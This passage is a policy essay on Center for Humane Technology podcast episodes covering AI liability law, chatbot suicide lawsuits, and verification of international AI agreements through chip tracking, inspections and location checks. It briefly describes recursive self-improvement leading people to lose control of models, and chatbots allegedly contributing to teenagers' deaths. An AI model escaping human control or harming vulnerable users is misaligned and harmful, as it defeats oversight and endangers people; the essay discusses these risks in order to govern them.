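Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament who worked on EU technology law, had already argued for rules in advance in Center for Humane Technology's *Can We Govern AI?* (2023). The worry behind the episode was that governments may be too late if they wait for more harm before acting. Schaake thought complexity was no excuse, because governments regulate chemicals, food and financial services reasonably well, and those are complicated too. She wanted regulators to have more money and stronger powers, since a $3 billion fine is only a cost of doing business for a company worth $200 billion.

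That last point applies equally to damages, so it does not favour regulation over liability. Her remarks on updates are a bigger problem for CHT. AI products change constantly and adapt to each user, but CHT's test for a bad design applies to the product at the moment of release. A court might struggle to establish which version of a chatbot a victim used, let alone what the developer knew about it then.

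Two later guests drew lessons from older industries. In Your Undivided Attention's *Weaponizing Uncertainty* (2025), the historian Naomi Oreskes explained that tobacco companies delayed regulation by spreading doubt about the science, calling for more research and telling smokers that the choice was theirs. Rob Bilott has spent nearly three decades in legal battles over PFAS, long-lasting industrial chemicals now found in water, soil and blood. Center for Humane Technology's *Forever Chemicals, Forever Consequences* (2025) presents PFAS as a reason to prevent irreversible harm from AI. The example supports Schaake's position better than Mock's, because court-ordered payments cannot remove the chemicals from people's blood.

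### The AI Roadmap

By April 2026, the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) was asking for much more than liability. In the episode *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, CHT's policy director, Camille Carlton, and senior policy analyst, Pete Furlong, introduced a report with seven principles and discussed four of them. Under those four, companies should be accountable for harm from their products, be open about them, and show that they are safe before release. AI should respect people's humanity and not exploit it, and it should help workers instead of replacing them. Carlton also hoped for AI that strengthens democracy and rights instead of concentrating power, and for strict limits on how people build and use it.

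The report proposes changes to norms, laws and design under each principle. For accountability, people would see AI as a product and hold the company responsible, not just the user. Laws would make this binding, and companies would respond with safer designs. For respecting humanity, people would stop treating AI as human. Lawmakers would refuse to give AI legal personhood, and designers would reconsider features such as invented life stories and constant agreement with the user. Furlong thinks the three changes strengthen one another, because people who see AI as a product will demand better laws, and safer products will then change what people expect.

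Furlong compared this to seat belts and airbags, which people expect carmakers to install. The comparison is awkward for someone promoting liability, because a federal safety rule has required seat belts in new American cars since 1968. He also said that embedded accountability makes a lot of prescriptive regulation unnecessary, but he and Carlton later asked for safety tests before release, independent audits and whistleblower protection. These positions are consistent if liability is meant for ordinary harms and advance rules for the worst ones, but neither of them made that distinction.

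The roadmap goes well beyond liability in its treatment of jobs. Workers who lose their jobs to a working product cannot sue its developer, so Furlong suggested apprenticeships, taxes that favour spending on workers, and contributions from AI companies to help the people they displace. He acknowledged that no single policy would be enough.

### Objections and replies

Some harms could be larger than a company's assets. If the developer in the invented case had only $100 million, it could not lose more than that, so the test would save it at most $1 million even if it were certain to be sued successfully. The Future of Life Institute proposes letting victims recover the whole sum from any frontier developer involved in making the model, which helps if one of them can pay. Governments could also require insurance, as the US does for nuclear power plants. Courts could award punitive damages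 for smaller accidents that might easily have been disasters, so that developers pay for the risk before a disaster happens. These measures would do little about a catastrophe that no insurer could cover or that left no working courts. For those risks, the case for setting rules in advance seems very strong.

Causation is the main difficulty in the chatbot lawsuits that CHT has supported, because suicide rarely has a single cause. Sewell Setzer, 14, killed himself after an intimate relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, and Adam Raine, 16, killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In its November 2025 reply to the Raine family's suit, OpenAI blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. CHT would answer that a developer should expect distressed teenagers to use its product in ways its terms forbid. That answers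 the misuse argument, but the family would still have to persuade a jury that a safer design would probably have saved Adam.

Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's words because users have a right to receive them. Carlton told listeners that accepting this argument would begin to give chatbots legal personhood, which would let companies blame the chatbot for any harm. The personhood claim is a stretch, because readers' right to receive books doesn't make books people. The defence could still make it very hard to sue over anything a chatbot writes. Law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discussed the case for the Hoover Institution (2025), together with an activist's suit against Meta over false accusations by its AI. American courts do award damages for some speech, including defamation of the kind alleged against Meta.

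In May 2025 Anne Conway, the judge in the Setzer case, let most of the claims go ahead, including product liability claims about the app's design. She was not ready to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage. A year later Furlong said there are "no clear legal mechanisms" for holding AI companies accountable. Conway's ruling shows that this was too strong, though one trial judge's early ruling doesn't bind other courts.

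Courts are slow, as CHT concedes in its own framework when it discusses how the law ordinarily develops case by case. Harris said on the roadmap episode that he and Raskin were already talking in 2013 about the need for a tobacco-style trial of social media. The verdicts against Meta and Google over addictive design came in 2026, according to CHT's episode list. AI models change far more in 13 years than most products do. Writers for Lawfare give the usual reply, that the threat of a judgment or an expensive settlement can change a company's behaviour before any verdict. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025. Both companies were also under pressure from regulators and the press, so the changes can't be credited to the lawsuits alone. Character.AI and Google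 then agreed in January 2026 to settle with Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, which spared her a trial but meant that the case would set no precedent on whether a chatbot is a product.

Liability could also be a heavy burden on small developers, who cannot afford years in court. CHT exempts small businesses that merely use AI, but not those that develop it, so a five-person start-up that develops a medical model would face the same duties as Google. For open-weight models, CHT would treat anyone who makes material changes as a new developer, which is fair to the original one. But the original developer would still have to guard against foreseeable misuse, and it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A university might reasonably decide not to publish its model. Whether that is a loss or a benefit depends on how dangerous open models are, which Tang and the hosts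 disagree about.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union has gone further than the US. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product and does not require victims to prove that the developer was careless. A court can presume a defect or its link to the harm when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is likely true. This is much more generous to victims than CHT's framework, where the presumption favours the developer. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies only to products that reach the market after that date, so European victims of today's chatbots will mostly have to rely on the old rules.

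The US has no federal law of this kind. The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would define AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. It is the closest of the federal bills to what CHT wants. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The liability rule would presumably cover an AI agent that damages a stranger's website, but it might not cover one that wastes its own user's money. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a case in which OpenAI's Operator reportedly did the latter. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months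 to start.

The draft would not override stronger state laws, and states have been more active than Congress. By 12 March 2025, legislators in ten states had filed 11 AI liability bills, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Legislators have filed AI ‘duty of care’ liability bills in 10 states* (2025). Since January 2026, a California law called AB 316 has also barred the argument that Air Canada tried. A company that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend itself in the state's courts by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though the person suing must still prove the rest of the case.

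## Agreements between countries and how to check them

A liability law in one country does little about a dangerous model trained in another. On 18 June 2026 the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) released an episode about this problem, *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*. Harris interviewed Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress and Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), two Washington think tanks. They discussed verification, which means checking that a party is keeping an agreement instead of taking its word for it.

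### Why chips?

Fist said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all recently supported having the option of a worldwide slowdown. The companies were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Capabilities might then grow so fast that people lose control of the models, or use them to do harm before anyone has prepared. But Anthropic had pointed out that a laboratory that slows down alone just gives up its lead. Harris thought countries were in the same position, since each would suspect the other of carrying on in a secret data centre.

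An agreement between such rivals has to limit something that outsiders can count. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models, so Egan would start with compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI. Chips are physical objects that come from very few companies. By Fist's estimates, Nvidia designs about 90 per cent of the world's AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of those, and large US cloud companies use around 70 per cent. The Nvidia figure may be too high, because Google and Amazon also design chips for their own data centres, but they rely on TSMC too.

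China is a more serious exception. Egan said that it was slowly building its own chip industry, and the more it succeeds, the less anyone can achieve through American and Taiwanese suppliers.

### How the checks would work

Chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia already have a secure area that can sign a record of what they ran. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the program, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. Changing any part of a file changes its hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. A company could therefore publish the hash of its usage log and keep the log private. An inspector who later sees the log can recalculate the hash to check whether anyone has altered it. However, the company has to choose to make the record, and a record from one chip doesn't show what other chips did. Fist thought today's chips could support a basic system, but called it "extremely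 brittle" because a determined government could tamper with them.

Data centres can also measure how much power their chips use, how busy they are and for how long, without looking at the data being processed. Early research suggests that these signals can separate training a model from running one. Harris imagined a treaty that allowed everyone to run GPT-5 but nobody to train GPT-6. Egan corrected him, because the signals may show that someone is training a model but not which one. They would therefore suit a ban on all large training runs better than a ban on one dangerous model. Telling training from running may also get harder, since in much of modern training a model produces answers that are then graded, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

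Engineers are also developing devices that would sit beside the chips in existing data centres and report on how people use them. Countries could then check old hardware without replacing it. The devices are still at an early stage, and Egan expected that securing them against a sophisticated state would take well over a year.

Inspecting AI chips needs no new technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses seals and cameras and carries out about 3,000 inspections a year. Fist estimated that the world had about 20 million AI chips. His team calculated that 10,000 inspections a year would give 90 per cent confidence that all the chips were where they should be.

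Random selection is what keeps the number manageable. Suppose that 1 per cent of sites break the rules, and that inspectors always recognise a violation when they visit. Each visit has a 99 per cent chance of finding nothing, so the chance that *n* random visits find at least one violation is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 230 visits, this comes to 1 − 0.099, or about 90 per cent. The result is nearly the same for 5,000 sites as for 500,000. But if inspectors recognise only half of the violations, they need 460 visits for the same result. If only one site in a thousand breaks the rules, they need about 2,300 visits, even if they recognise every violation.

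Fist did not explain what one of his 10,000 inspections would cover. If each covered a single random chip, they would have a 90 per cent chance of catching a country that had moved about 4,600 of the 20 million chips, though they could not show that every chip was in place. That would still be useful, because companies train frontier models on far more than 4,600 chips.

The calculation assumes a complete list of sites, but inspectors cannot randomly select a data centre they do not know about. Egan acknowledged that a lot of compute is probably untracked already. Large data centres are easy to see from space, but this is partly because their owners have had little reason to hide them. Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting only the sites Iraq had declared. After the programme was discovered in 1991, the agency got stronger powers to look elsewhere, and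 Egan took this as evidence that an imperfect system can improve.

Location checks could replace some of the visits. A server sends a message to a chip over the internet and times the reply. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the message spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way. Light covers about 300,000 kilometres a second, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres:

300,000 km/s × 0.005 s = 1,500 km

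A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in Beijing, some 4,500 kilometres away, because the signal would have to travel faster than light. The chip is probably closer than the speed of light alone would allow, since signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed and the chip needs time to answer. A smuggler cannot fake a nearby location by delaying the reply, because a delay makes the chip look farther away. Nvidia has already built this location check, which makes it the readiest of the new tools, but it does not show what the chip is doing.

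### Is there enough time?

Fist thought he had dealt with nearly everyone working on the engineering side of verification, and estimated that there were fewer than 50 of them. New hardware is also slow to arrive, because manufacturers fix a chip's design about a year before production, and the new chips would take at least another year to make up most of the world's compute. Even a design ready in June 2026 would therefore not be in most AI chips before mid-2028. Many people at the frontier laboratories expected recursive self-improvement before then, by the end of 2027.

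Fist proposed combining today's chips with inspections, which he thought could produce something usable within 12 months. OpenAI and Anthropic could practise by verifying each other's data centres. He also wanted a much bigger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that tests frontier models. It had about 30 staff and a budget of $15 million, only slightly more than the figure mentioned in Harari's conversation two years earlier, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute.

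Egan wanted experts from other countries to take part. When China blocked Australian lobsters in 2020, supposedly because they contained traces of metal, Australia tested them and declared them safe, but this did not settle the dispute. She expects that an American finding about a Chinese data centre would not settle a dispute either unless neutral experts confirmed it.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more cautious about what is possible now. Their Oxford report is not fully independent of the episode, since Egan is one of its many co-authors. It rates several kinds of agreement:

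| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pooling resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

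Harack and colleagues conclude that the agreement Fist and Egan care about most, on computation in data centres, cannot be verified today. They differ from Fist partly because he would accept a fragile system if it came quickly, while they wanted one that still worked under pessimistic assumptions. For example, they assumed that developers could spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, whereas Fist was thinking of a few huge ones. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. They suggest installing special verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides have checked. Software there could examine one country's secret records and report to the other only whether they comply. This might work within a few years, which is encouraging, but it could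 be too late if the laboratories' 18-month forecast is right.

### The nuclear precedents

Harris opened the episode by recalling that Robert Oppenheimer said in 1965 that it was 20 years too late to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Five countries had them then, and only nine have them now. Harris believes technology for checking agreements was a large part of why so few others got them, but his guests overstated the strength of their two main examples.

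Fist's first example was the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has about 300 monitoring stations worldwide. He called it a big success because no country that signed it has tested a nuclear weapon since. Egan added that a ban had been held up for years because experts doubted that anyone could tell an underground test from an earthquake. The stations have since detected all six North Korean tests. But the treaty has never entered into force, because it still needs ratification by the US, China and several other countries. North Korea never signed it. Good monitoring was evidently not enough to get these governments to bind themselves, although most of them have refrained from testing anyway.

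His other example was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which the US and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. An American X-ray device called CargoScan measured the diameter of missiles leaving a Soviet factory by rail without revealing the more sensitive parts of their design. Fist said people cite this device as the key to the treaty. But Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty in December 1987, and inspectors appear to have installed CargoScan only afterwards. The prospect of such checks may well have made the treaty easier to sign, and Harack and colleagues also credit new ways of verifying missiles. If the device did come later, that is mildly good news for AI agreements, because governments could sign one before all the equipment is ready.

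### A race or a trap?

Ben Buchanan, the former White House AI director, is more worried about who wins. He helped write the original controls on chip exports to China. On 12 November 2026 he came on the podcast to discuss *The Bitter Struggle*, his new book with Tantum Collins on why open societies must stay ahead of closed ones. Buchanan is not against talking to China, and took part in the first US–China meeting on AI risk, in Geneva in 2024. He told the hosts that he preferred the word "competition" and that the book did not call the contest with China a "race". According to a correction in the Center for Humane Technology's notes, the book uses "race" a handful of times and compares the contest to an arms race and the Space Race.

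The hosts think the race is a trap. If China pauses, the US can pull ahead by continuing, and if China continues, the US falls behind by pausing, so the US has a reason to continue either way. China can reason the same way, so both end up with a danger that neither wants. Harris told Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) that the race changes once people fear everybody losing more than they fear losing to a rival. This seems right, but verification would still be necessary, because a frightened government would want to pause only if it knew that the other side was pausing too.

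Buchanan's argument is strongest while no such agreement exists, and the hosts are not asking the US to stop alone. The practical conflict is over chips. Fist proposed "conditional export controls", under which the US would block exports of powerful chips by default but allow them to go to more countries if they had features such as location checks. The CHIP Security Act, a bill before Congress, takes up the idea of location checks. Under Fist's proposal, Nvidia could sell more chips, and more of the chips abroad could be checked. A complete ban gives China a stronger reason to make its own chips, which would not have those features. But every chip China receives under such a deal also strengthens its AI, which Buchanan wants to prevent.

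US policy has moved towards tighter controls. CNAS's *We Need AI Treaties. This Is How We Get Them* (2026) links to an analysis of a Commerce Department rule issued on 16 November 2026 on Chinese companies' remote use of chips. Remote use lets a company train models on chips in another country without importing them. President Trump has also rejected calls to slow down. In September he told reporters: "Whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in Hendrix, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, 2026). In the five polls Hendrix compares, 55 to 77 per cent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

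### What happened with the ozone layer

The atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon gave the hosts a more hopeful precedent in 2025. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to phase out the chemicals responsible. In Your Undivided Attention's *The Crisis That United Humanity*, Solomon remembered fearing that the discovery would stay in scientific journals because people might not care about a place as remote as Antarctica. Center for Humane Technology's *From Ozone to AI* summarizes her lessons by saying that people act when a crisis feels personal, when they can perceive it and when they have a practical solution.

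Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, according to Times Higher Education's *Susan Solomon*. A 2016 paper by Solomon found the first signs that the ozone hole was healing. The podcast's notes wrongly suggest that all of these countries were in Montreal in 1987, when only about two dozen governments signed at first. This makes the precedent more useful, since an AI agreement could also start with a few countries and grow.

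AI does not meet the third condition nearly as well. Manufacturers could replace the harmful chemicals and go on selling refrigerators, whereas a country that gives up a more powerful AI model has no harmless substitute. Banned chemicals are also easier to detect than a secret training run, which leaves nothing in the air for other countries to measure. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that someone was producing one of the chemicals again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China.

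### The Reykjavik meeting

On 11 October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev met at Höfði House in Reykjavik to discuss nuclear weapons. They left without a deal, but signed a missile treaty the following year. Exactly 40 years after the meeting, Harris and Raskin joined 15 world leaders in the same house to discuss coordination on AI. The next day they recorded an episode with Halla Tómasdóttir, the president of Iceland, and CHT released it on 16 October.

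Tómasdóttir, President Nataša Pirc Musar of Slovenia and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed the original of *A Call from Reykjavík* (2026) on 12 October, and others can add their names online. It calls on everyone with the power to shape the future to "lead with responsibility". Tómasdóttir is more concrete in *Human Judgement Is the Most Powerful Technology in the AI Age* (Tómasdóttir, 2026), writing that people must not surrender judgement, accountability or conscience to machines.

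The Call is a moral commitment that does not bind any country, and inspectors cannot check whether someone has led responsibly the way they can count chips. One obvious weakness of the comparison with 1986 is that Reagan and Gorbachev controlled the weapons they were discussing, while none of the Call's three original signers governs a country that builds frontier AI. The presidencies of Iceland and Slovenia are also largely ceremonial. The meeting could still make an agreement easier to imagine, which is CHT's main hope. A separate appeal by the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister for more control over AI development had more political weight, with signatures from 22 leaders in 20 countries.

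### The talks between Trump and Xi

The US and China had begun to discuss AI before the Fist and Egan episode. Harris suggested that the reason was Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Fist agreed and said that both governments were worried about criminals or terrorists getting such a tool.

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments issued written statements. They agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House said they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

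Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department issued its new chip rule. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but Trump gave no details. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that they clearly differed over international rules.

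The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement, telling CNBC that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Harack and colleagues put AI-enabled weapons among the hardest things to verify. An inspector who examines a drone after a strike may have no way of knowing whether a person chose the target.

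Bessent described the agreement on military AI in a television interview. By contrast, both governments put the September incident channel in writing, but it only lets them talk when something goes wrong and does not limit what either may build.
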